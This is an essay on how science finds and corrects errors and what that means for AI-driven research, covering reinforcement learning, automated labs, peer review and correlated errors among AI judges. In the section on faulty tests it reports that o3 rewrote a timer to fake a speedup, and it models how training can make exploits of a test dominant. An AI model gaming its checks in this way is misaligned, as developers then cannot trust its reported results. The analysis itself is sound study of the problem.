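Argon's doubters conceded within a few years, which is unusual for an argument between experts. Michael Strevens, a philosopher at New York University, offers an explanation in *The Knowledge Machine* (2020). He thinks scientists are as ambitious and partisan as anyone else, and that they have no objective method for measuring how strongly a result supports a theory. In his view, modern science differs from other inquiry because it follows a rule about how to argue, which he calls the iron rule of explanation. The rule requires scientists to settle their disputes by empirical tests. A test between two theories is an observation with a possible outcome that one theory can explain and the other can't.

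The rule covers only public argument. A physicist may privately believe a theory because it is beautiful or suits their religion, but they can't use that as an argument in a journal. Anyone who wants to win the argument therefore has to measure something. Strevens thinks this is why scientists put up with extraordinarily tedious work. Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally, who raced each other to identify a brain hormone, had to process tissue from millions of sheep and pigs. Strevens also calls the rule irrational in a sense, because it excludes considerations that might be good reasons to believe something.

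A measurement can still need a good deal of interpretation. In 1919 British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse to measure how far its gravity bends light. Einstein's theory predicted 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), twice the value derived from Newton's. Two telescopes gave results near Einstein's prediction. A third gave about 0.9, close to Newton's, but Arthur Eddington and his colleagues set that result aside because the telescope's images were blurred. Strevens doesn't think this undermines his account. Scientists who disagreed with Eddington had to make further measurements, which eventually became so precise that personal judgement hardly mattered. On this view, scientists get the correction a superior teacher would supply from many tests over a long time, any one of which may be wrong.

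### Training against a checker

Reinforcement learning can automate part of this process when a checker supplies the scores. In a common version, each attempt at a problem changes the model's weights by η(R − b)∇ln π. Here R is the attempt's score, b is the average score, π is the probability the model gave to the attempt, ∇ln π is the change in weights that would raise that probability fastest, and η is a small step size.

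Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, and the checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score is 0.01, so training pushes the model towards each correct attempt with a strength of 0.99 and away from each wrong one with a strength of 0.01. But if the model never succeeds, every score equals the average, so the weights don't change and the checker can't help.

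AlphaGo Zero avoids this difficulty because every game of Go has a winner. Its predecessor, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned by imitating human games. According to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and the rules, and learned by repeating four steps.

1. Given a position, the program's neural network produces a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
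2. Before each move, the program looks ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations and arrives at improved move probabilities, π (a different quantity from the π above).
3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules give the result z, which is +1 or −1.
4. Training reduces (z − v)² − Σ π ln p, along with a small penalty on large weights.

The second part of that formula is the same error that pretraining reduces, but its target is the moves the program's own search preferred instead of words a person wrote.

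After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had earlier won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

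Go programs trained by self-play still have gaps. Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a strong public program that learned this way, and it beat KataGo in more than 97 percent of their games. People could learn the opponent's main trick, which is to surround a group of stones in a way KataGo misjudges. Self-play corrects mistakes only in the kinds of positions it reaches, much as an experiment corrects only the beliefs it tests.

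Proof search works in a similar way. A proof in Lean is a series of steps, and after each one Lean either rejects the step or reports what remains to prove. A program can therefore search for proofs the way it would search for moves in a game. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe such a program, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). Software turned about a million written problems into some 80 million formal ones, which AlphaProof practised proving or disproving. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into Lean, it solved three of the six, including one that only five human contestants solved. It took up to three days on some problems, whereas the contestants had nine hours. For the hardest problems, it trained on many variations of the question, some easy enough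 to solve and learn from. AI systems have since worked on research mathematics as well.

### A judge better than the producer

Byrnes quotes Quintin Pope in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* as saying that this kind of learning needs "a generator-discriminator gap in the domain in question", meaning that a system has to be better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. It can then produce many outputs, score them and train on the best. Both of these systems meet that condition.

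The judge need not be perfect. Suppose that 10 percent of a model's answers are right, and that a judge accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. The odds of being right are then three times as high for accepted answers as for all answers. If the model trains until its answers are as good as the accepted ones, and the judge remains equally accurate, repeated rounds raise the share of right answers from 10 percent to 25, 50, 75 and then 90 percent. A judge that accepted 90 percent of both right and wrong answers would not improve the model.

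AlphaGo Zero has two such checks on its play. The rules determine who won, and the search picks better moves than the network does alone. On the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games out of eleven, the network alone rated 3,055 and the full program 5,185. Byrnes accepts the condition but thinks Pope overlooks how much people's own judgement improves with practice.

### Missing, slow and faulty tests

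Companies train language models on mathematics and programming problems with known answers and hope that the skill carries over to the many fields where answers can't be checked. In early 2025, Byrnes wrote that the skill had carried over to some extent to new problems in science and engineering, but that he had heard models had become slightly worse at poetry.

Besides economics and law, Byrnes lists moral philosophy, military strategy and running a business. He imagines a critic replying that people have made no real progress in exactly these fields in fifty years. Armies give up outdated strategies only after disasters, the critic says, and markets remove bad companies through bankruptcy. Byrnes calls this much too strong but partly true. To the extent that it is true, people look more like AI systems, since both would improve mainly where something external reveals their mistakes.

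Tests can also give unclear answers. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* discusses a 2011 finding that later studies called into question. In 2012 researchers pooled five groups of patients and concluded that the effect was real but smaller than first claimed. A model trained on any one of these studies could have received the wrong correction. One remedy is to use simulated biology, as a test called SciGym does, because the simulator's designers know the right answer. But it isn't clear how well success in simulation carries over to real data, and a simulator can't contain a mechanism that nobody has discovered. For example, scientists still don't fully know how metformin, a common diabetes drug, works.

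Speed is another difference. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, about 19 a second, while Rayleigh waited eight months to rule out one explanation.

A checker may also reward the wrong thing. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, gives an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When METR asked o3, an OpenAI model, to make a program run faster, the model rewrote the timer so that it always showed a fast result. Lean has a milder version of this weakness, since it can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement but not that the statement means what its author intended.

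Training can make such exploits more common, as a modified version of the earlier example shows. Suppose 10 percent of a model's attempts are right, 89 percent are wrong, and 1 percent exploit a flaw in the test. The test passes 90 percent of the right attempts, 30 percent of the wrong ones and all of the exploits. After four rounds of training on whatever passed, 79 percent of attempts are right and 12 percent are exploits. After thirty rounds, 70 percent are exploits. A developer who checked only the early rounds would think the training had worked.

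### The enzyme system that Claude found

In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its own model, Claude, found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

The search concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that standard software sorts genetic sequences by features someone chose in advance, so it misses other unusual features. Experts who inspect sequences by eye can notice more, but there are far too many sequences for them to read. The team therefore had Claude survey 1.9 billion protein clusters. About 950 agents, copies of the model that worked on their own with software tools, ran for 21 hours. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética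 de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that they gathered more than 200,000 possible reverse transcriptases, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed those to about 20.

One agent noticed that, in viruses that infect bacteria, the DNA beside the gene for one of these enzymes repeated at regular intervals. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, has a similar pattern. Anthropic's scientists then examined data from bacteria infected with one of these viruses, which another group had published in 2022, and found that the repeats produced many small RNA molecules. They put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria and detected the small RNAs again. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does. People carried out all the experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic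 unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a summary of his interview with *The New York Times*, reports that he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same 2022 data. He had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes to Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them.

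Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Mestre told CNN he could not prove that Anthropic took his work. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the announcement suggested. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research had identified the underlying enzyme, and claims credit for recognising the repeats beside it.

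The agents' records give Anthropic some support. Yoon and colleagues say Claude found the pattern by reading the DNA itself, and trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. That is evidence about how the agent recognised the repeats, but it doesn't show why this enzyme looked worth examining or how much the scientists' instructions narrowed the search. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the report's six authors were senior molecular biologists. As with vintage models, it is hard to rule out that the answer was already in the training data.

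If both groups' accounts are accurate, the discovery is a multiple in Merton's sense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a third group, at Stanford, had independently described a comparable but distinct system. In any case, the new information came from sequencing machines and the 2022 experiment, much as the first hint of argon lay in Cavendish's report. Claude, like Mestre, found something that earlier researchers had recorded without recognising.

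### Laboratories with AI in the loop

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks came closer to an AI system running its own experiments. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that makes proteins outside living cells. The model proposed mixtures of ingredients, robots tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and lowered the cost of producing one protein by about 40 percent. People still prepared materials and supervised the work, and nobody yet knows how far the recipe would help with other proteins. The experiments gave GPT-5 information it lacked, but only about how to improve a known process.

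Adaptyv Bio, a company that tests proteins in an automated laboratory, describes a similar arrangement in which a general model plans, specialised software designs molecules, and machines measure them. Anthropic tested how well Claude could do the planning and design for protein binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two Claude models achieved hit rates above 20 percent across 15 targets with minimal human involvement. Rates for individual targets ranged from zero to 90 percent. The models could have left out the failed designs if they had been able to identify them, so the measurements supplied knowledge the models didn't have. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that these results are self-reported.

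By November 2026, Anthropic's biology group had another result, on vaults. These are hollow, barrel-shaped particles found in animal cells, and nobody knows their purpose. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that the team used Claude to search 15 billion proteins for relatives of the main vault protein, and found them in bacteria and in viruses that infect bacteria. The team put candidate genes into *E. coli*. Fifteen yielded protein that could be purified, and seven of those formed vault-like particles. One, from a virus, contains 96 copies of the protein, compared with 78 in a human vault.

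Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, was not surprised by the search results, because earlier work had pointed to such proteins in bacteria. He thought the real advance was the laboratory proof that the particles form. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had recently joined the project as an adviser, said it was hard to separate Claude's contribution from the effect of the company's money.

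Physics has older examples. Krenn and Champion write that Krenn's programs have designed quantum-optics experiments that no physicist had found, and that laboratories have built many of them. It usually took weeks to understand why a design worked. The programs search through arrangements whose behaviour physicists can already calculate, so they can find a surprising use of known laws much more easily than a new law.

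An automated laboratory also needs a reliable way to recognise success. In 2023 researchers reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Leeman, Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues re-examined its X-ray measurements in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that it had made no new materials. The robots had done real experiments, but the automatic analysis of some X-ray patterns was wrong, and many of the products were probably known compounds whose atoms were less neatly ordered than the predictions assumed.

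Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that biology depends on fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct, and that robotics isn't close to matching this. The GPT-5 experiments suited machines because each test was a small variation on the last. Rayleigh's and Ramsay's work on argon was much less repetitive, and nearly every result changed what they needed to build next.

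## Criticism: how wrong ideas are found and dropped

Experiments take time and money, so researchers have to decide which ideas are worth testing. They do this mostly by criticising one another's ideas, looking for mistakes in the reasoning, conflicts with known facts, and simpler explanations.

Even crude criticism saves a lot of work. Suppose one idea in a hundred is right and each test takes a month. A laboratory that picked ideas at random would need about 100 months per success. Now suppose colleagues first throw out 90 percent of the wrong ideas and, by mistake, 10 percent of the right ones, which then go untested. Out of 1,000 ideas, 9 right and 99 wrong ones remain, so each success takes 12 months of testing.

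Criticism also has to find errors when nobody can run the necessary experiment yet. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated from the Earth's heat loss that the planet was between 20 and 400 million years old, and he later settled on the low end. That left too little time for evolution as Darwin imagined it, and nobody could yet measure the age of a rock. In 1895 John Perry, Kelvin's former assistant, pointed out that the calculation assumed heat moves through the deep interior as slowly as through surface rock. If the interior carried heat better, the Earth could be billions of years old. The first radioactive dates, published in 1907, reached about two billion years. Perry found the weak premise without any new measurement, though he persuaded few people at the time.

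### From the Royal Society to anonymous referees

Organised scientific criticism dates from the 1660s. A group of natural philosophers founded the Royal Society in London in 1660, and its members watched experiments together and argued about them. In 1665 the first two scientific journals appeared, the *Journal des sçavans* in Paris and the *Philosophical Transactions* in London. Journals let strangers read a claim and attack it. When Newton published his theory of colours in the *Transactions* in 1672, Robert Hooke, Christiaan Huygens and others sent objections, and the dispute went on for years.

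Formal refereeing, in which an editor asks experts to judge a paper before printing it, came much later. The Royal Society began to collect written reports in the early 1830s, and its first two referees, William Whewell and John Lubbock, disagreed about the paper they reviewed. *Nature* did not send every paper to outside referees until 1973. Science made most of its famous advances without this system, so an AI research community would not necessarily need it. It would need some way for others to criticize a claim and for that criticism to affect whether the claim is accepted.

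Refereeing can work very well, though. In 1936 Einstein and his assistant Nathan Rosen sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that gravitational waves do not exist. The editor sent it to an anonymous referee, who found a mistake, and Einstein withdrew the paper in anger. The referee, the physicist Howard Percy Robertson, later explained the problem to Einstein's next assistant, and the version Einstein published in 1937 accepted that the waves exist. Robertson found the mistake 79 years before instruments first detected the waves, in 2015.

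### Two committees, one paper

Most referees are less reliable than Robertson. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice measured how often referees agree by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. One committee accepted 43 papers in total, and the other accepted only 22 of those.

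The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0 percent. Each committee accepted about 22.7 percent of papers. If they had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1 percent. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They agreed even less about which papers were best. One committee picked 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other picked 25, but only 3 were on both lists.

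Some of these papers were borderline. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted a near miss and a narrow acceptance as agreement, the disagreement rate fell to 16.0 percent. Authors aren't much more consistent, since co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about a third of the time.

Cortes and Lawrence looked for the source of the disagreement by splitting each score into three parts: the quality all referees see in the paper, the referee's general harshness, and that referee's own opinion of the paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so after removing harshness, about half of the variation in scores was personal opinion. Seven years later, the scores of accepted papers had no detectable relation to their citation counts, though rejected papers with higher scores had received more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers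 but bad at identifying good ones.

Peer review that reliably removes bad work is useful even if it can't rank the rest, and a rejected paper can go elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence found later versions of 680 papers that their conference had rejected. They also warn against making consistency the goal. Two committees that accepted papers by counting references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. If committees are going to make mistakes anyway, it may be better for them to make different ones, so that no type of paper is rejected everywhere.

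### When scientists should disagree

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community does better if its members pursue rival theories, even when they all agree on which theory is most likely to be true.

For example, suppose 40 researchers can choose between two approaches to a problem, at most one of which can work. If n people pursue approach A, they succeed with probability 0.6n/(n + 10), and if n people pursue approach B, they succeed with probability 0.3n/(n + 10). Each extra person on an approach helps less than the one before, so if all 40 chose A, the last few would be more useful on B.

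| How researchers choose | On A | On B | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the more promising approach | 40 | 0 | 48% |
| Each maximises the chance of making the discovery personally | 30 | 10 | 60% |
| Best possible split | 25 | 15 | 61% |

In the middle row, researchers want credit. Someone working on A has a 0.6/(n + 10) chance of making the discovery, so people move to the less crowded approach until both offer the same chance. Kitcher concluded, surprisingly, that ambition can divide scientific labour better than a pure wish to be right.

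Copies of one AI model would probably assess the two approaches alike and all choose A. But a developer could assign 15 of them to B, which no one can do with a profession of independent scientists. How much this helps depends on how well the developer estimates the odds.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman asked how much scientists should tell one another while they are still undecided. In his simulations, published in 2007 and 2010, scientists choose between an old method whose success rate they know and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist uses whichever method they think is better, then updates their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. If the new method is better but everyone gives up on it, no one produces more evidence about it, so the community never discovers its mistake.

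Suppose a new treatment cures 60 percent of patients, but doctors think it cures either 60 or 40 percent. The old treatment cures 50 percent. A doctor tries the new treatment on ten patients, and only three recover. A result this bad or worse happens about 5 percent of the time. Three recoveries out of ten cut the odds that the new treatment is better to a fifth of what they were, so any doctor who hears of the result and was less than about 83 percent confident in the treatment will stop using it. If all doctors hear at once, they may all stop, but if only a few hear, the others will keep using it and can correct the mistake.

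Zollman found that groups in which each scientist saw only a few colleagues' results reached the right answer more often than groups that shared everything, although they took longer. His historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 E. D. Palmer examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients, using a stain that shows the ulcer-causing bacterium poorly, and reported no bacteria living in it. Most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and were right.

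Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that sharing less helps mainly when the problem is hard, meaning that the community is small, the two methods are nearly equal, and each scientist collects little data. Science has many problems like that. Byrnes gives AI copies' ability to merge what they have learned as a reason to expect fast progress, but on Zollman's account instant merging could also lock in an early mistake. Developers could prevent this by keeping some groups of copies apart for a while.

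### Judgement without a test

In Zollman's model, scientists learn only from results. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes credits mathematicians with discernment, which doesn't depend on results. He describes it as judging whether ideas are plausible, elegant and consistent with what people already know.

Byrnes treats discernment as separate from quickness. The mathematician Alexander Grothendieck described himself as clumsy beside colleagues who picked up new ideas as if at play, but he rebuilt the foundations of a large part of modern mathematics. Drawing on another writer, Byrnes credits this to Grothendieck's sense of which concepts were right. In Byrnes's account, discernment works a little like the error that training reduces, because it leaves a person dissatisfied with a poor explanation, sometimes for years, until they find a better one. It also improves with practice, even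 though no outside authority marks the answers.

Pope and Byrnes disagree about how much AI progress depends on new data. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope rejected the expectation that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did. Byrnes quotes him as saying that one of the only ways AI could improve very fast is by deliberately seeking out new training data, for example through a rapid cycle of biological experiments. Byrnes takes this to mean that one could measure how far an AI had gone beyond people by counting its new datasets and the computation used to train it, which he calls "complete nonsense". He compares evidence to the fuel of research and discernment to "the engine and steering wheel". Some scientists have made far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. In his own field, neuroscience, Byrnes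 often finds the data he needs in published papers that nobody has analysed well.

Mathematics is Byrnes's best case, but it supports him only in part. Venkatesh recalls in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines* that around 1900 mathematicians feared something was badly wrong with their subject. Their intuition had failed to anticipate functions that behaved strangely, and infinite sets led to contradictions. Mathematicians found these faults by thinking, without outside data, as Byrnes would predict. But to repair them they turned to explicit rules that didn't depend on intuition, such as David Hilbert's 1899 axioms for geometry.

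Mathematical work is also unusually easy to check. A reader can check a proof one step at a time without being able to find it, so long before Lean existed, people could tell good work from bad more easily than they could produce it. Economists have no such procedure for checking a theory of inflation. The fact that people built mathematics by telling good work from bad is therefore weak evidence that people or machines could do the same for economics.

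Venkatesh does support Byrnes on another point, that even a perfect checker leaves much to be judged. The axioms of a subject settle which answers are correct, but people decide which questions to ask and which definitions to adopt. His example is software that proved a single equation is enough to define a group, one of the basic structures of algebra. The result is correct, but the equation is so opaque that Venkatesh says he could never use it in a course.

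The physical sciences include cases for both sides. Rayleigh and Ramsay needed new measurements to find argon, but Perry and Robertson corrected leading physicists with no new data, and Claude noticed the repeats beside the enzyme gene in existing sequences. Pope's claim looks strongest when a question depends on something nobody has measured, and Byrnes's when the facts are already published. An AI system with good discernment might therefore advance quickly at first by working through the existing record, where an unknown amount remains to be found, then slow down as more of its questions came to need new experiments.

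### How many critics are a hundred copies?

AI developers could run huge numbers of critics cheaply, but the value of a second critic depends on whether they make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose that n judges make errors of variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the judges' average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Since m independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m, the group is worth

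effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

With 100 judges, this gives about 2 if ρ = 0.5 and about 17 if ρ = 0.05. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so even a million judges with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to about two independent judges.

The formula uses the correlation of errors, which is different from how often judges agree. Two excellent judges agree most of the time because both are right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same formula to repeated judgements by a single model, separately for correct and incorrect answers. Otherwise, an accurate model's errors would seem highly correlated simply because it was consistently right.

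Models from different companies tend to make mistakes on the same questions, so combining their judgments helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. The models' majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model and about 94 percent expected from independent judges with the same individual accuracies. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent expected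 from independent judges.

Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Across Kohli's three data sets, ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. This comparison somewhat favors people, because human majorities defined the right answers and Kohli simulated the annotators by drawing from pooled human answers.

Larger panels do no better. Li, Yu and Li found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) that 32 models were worth about 2.0 to 2.2 votes by a similar measure. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations between judges of 0.49 on two data sets with human ratings and 0.71 on a third, whose reference ratings came from GPT-4. These correlations imply ceilings of about 2.0 and 1.4 votes.

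Models' errors may become more alike as the models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

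Kim and colleagues also used each model's answers to mark the others. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves by accepting wrong answers they shared, and underrated stronger models by marking down correct answers to questions they had got wrong. This weakens the hope that AI systems can recognise work better than their own. However, the judges in this experiment only compared answers. Robertson followed Einstein's argument and found the step that failed, and a model that reads the reasoning might also catch an error it would have made itself.

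### Trials of AI reviewers

AI conferences are testing AI reviewers on real papers, partly because they can't find enough human referees. The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, a major conference whose reviewing ran from August to November 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to the human ones. The system examined each paper in separate stages, ran code to check calculations, searched the literature, and criticised its own draft review. It finished all the papers in under a day, for less than a dollar each.

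In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews put more emphasis on minor issues and contained more errors. Among committee members, 47 percent agreed that the AI had raised a concern a person would have had trouble catching, and 49 percent agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14 percent said it had changed their view of the paper.

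Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, studied ICLR 2026, another large conference, where detection software classified 21 percent of the 75,800 reviews as AI-generated. The AI reviews were more alike than the human ones. In a separate simulation with 60 papers, Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in 22 percent of its reviews, and no phrase was that common in human reviews. AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another and 0.15 with human scores. When a language model rewrote a paper without adding results, the paper's AI scores rose by an average of 0.45 points.

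Baumann and colleagues also found that human scores were better than AI scores at predicting which papers ICLR accepted. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people made the final decisions and the human average usually rested on more scores. Each paper had about four reviews, most of them by people.

In a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, some reviewers could use language models in limited ways and others could not use them at all (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). The rule had almost no effect on scores or decisions, which suggests that limited AI help changes little. But in a survey afterwards, 22.5 percent of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model anyway, so the two groups differed less than the design intended. AI use also threatens the independence of human referees. TecnoAndroid's *Peer review e intelligenza artificiale* reports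 that two Italian researchers received two identical referee reports, apparently because both referees had used the same AI. Their editor threw out both reports and looked for new referees.

The strongest claim for AI reviewers comes from King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They took 134 human reviews from a service that pays its referees well and had Claude review the same papers. Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'* reports that another company's model rated the AI review higher in every pair, and that three former journal editors preferred it in 87 percent of their comparisons. The editors saw only ten pairs, however, and the AI judge may have favored the kind of review Claude writes. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, found the paper interesting but thought its claims were too strong.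 When he gave it to a newer version of Claude with King and Worthington's own prompt, the model recommended major revisions, which should presumably matter to anyone who trusts AI reviews as much as the paper recommends.

AI systems have a clearer advantage at finding planted errors. In a 2008 study, 607 human reviewers found 27 percent of the errors that researchers had planted in three papers on clinical trials. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish press report, says that the best of 15 language models found 96 percent in the same test and the weakest found more than half. The human reviewers were not told to list every error, and many may have stopped at the first fatal one, so the true gap is probably smaller.

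Critics have to judge the value of ideas as well as find errors, and this seems harder for AI. *ReviewerToo* (2025), which tested AI reviewers with different assigned personalities, found them good at checking facts and covering the literature but weaker at judging whether a method was new or a theoretical contribution mattered. Human referees don't seem very good at this either, judging by the citation record of the 2014 NeurIPS papers. But they disagree with one another, so one committee may recognise a good idea that another missed. King and Worthington themselves warn that AI tends towards conventional and majority views, and that relying on it could make science more uniform.

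### Varying the models and their roles

The usual reply is that developers can restore diversity by using different models and giving them different jobs, but the evidence on different models is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge product data, and found an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Adding a new family therefore helped more than adding a new prompt, and the full panel beat every individual judge. In Kohli's tests the difference was much smaller, with 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and the three most similar pairs of models all came from different companies. Even at a correlation of 0.34, a panel of any size is no more effective than about three independent judges.

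Li and colleagues took panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two models in each. This raised one measure of the panel's effective size by 25 to 56 percent and slightly improved accuracy. The models they added ranked between 15th and 32nd individually, while those they removed ranked between 1st and 6th. Choosing the best individual critics therefore did not produce the best group, which fits Kitcher's argument about researchers.

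Giving copies of a model different roles may help more than using different models. The formula doesn't include this benefit because it counts votes on a single question. If one copy of a model recalculates the statistics in a paper, another searches for earlier publications, and a third looks for a simpler explanation, their contributions add up even if all three would make the same mistake on any one of these tasks. The AAAI-26 system divided its work this way. A program that recalculates a table also isn't prone to the same errors as the language model.

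This works for criticism that people can break into separate checks. Judging whether an unfamiliar theory deserves ten years of work can't be divided that way, so a hundred copies of a model may do it little better than one. Most of the measurements above come from tasks with an answer key, and for new theories the answer may take decades to arrive. Better vintage models could shorten the wait. Researchers could give several of them, with cutoffs soon after 1912, Alfred Wegener's case for continental drift, which most geologists rejected until the 1960s, along with theories from the same years that deserved rejection. To do better than those geologists, a model would have to back continental drift without also backing the bad theories.

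## How knowledge is kept and passed to the next generation

An idea that has withstood criticism still has to reach the next generation. Mendel's rules of inheritance were in print for 34 years before biologists used them.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared cultural accumulation to a ratchet, a mechanism that turns forwards but can't slip back. People keep an improvement until someone finds a better one, so each generation starts from a higher point than the last. Over many generations this produces tools and skills that, according to *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, nobody could have created in a single lifetime.

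The ratchet works only if people invent improvements and copy them accurately enough that they last. Tomasello thought other animals fail at copying, but this is disputed. The biologist Kevin Laland suggested they may be unable to judge which of two methods works better. If he is right, a chimpanzee could copy perfectly and still make no progress, because it would copy bad methods as readily as good ones.

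### Copying without knowing why

Bitter manioc, a root that feeds many people in the Amazon, contains compounds that release cyanide. Some communities in Colombia scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Just boiling the roots removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness. Even a clever cook who skipped the other steps would see nothing wrong, because the slow poisoning takes years to appear.

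Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, uses this case to argue that people often do better by copying every step than by working things out for themselves. The cooks he describes can't say what most of the steps are for. In his account, useful habits survive because people copy successful people, and the habits can become far more sophisticated than anyone's understanding of them.

*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* accepts that copying works while conditions stay the same, but argues that people who don't know why a method works can't adapt it when conditions change.

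The Royal Navy lost its cure for scurvy because nobody knew that the vitamin C in lemon juice was the active ingredient. It began issuing lemon juice to sailors in 1795 and almost eliminated the disease. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C. Steamships had shortened most voyages by then, so the mistake did little visible harm until scurvy struck a British Arctic expedition in 1875. Many doctors then concluded that scurvy came from tainted meat.

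### Paper planes and rolling wheels

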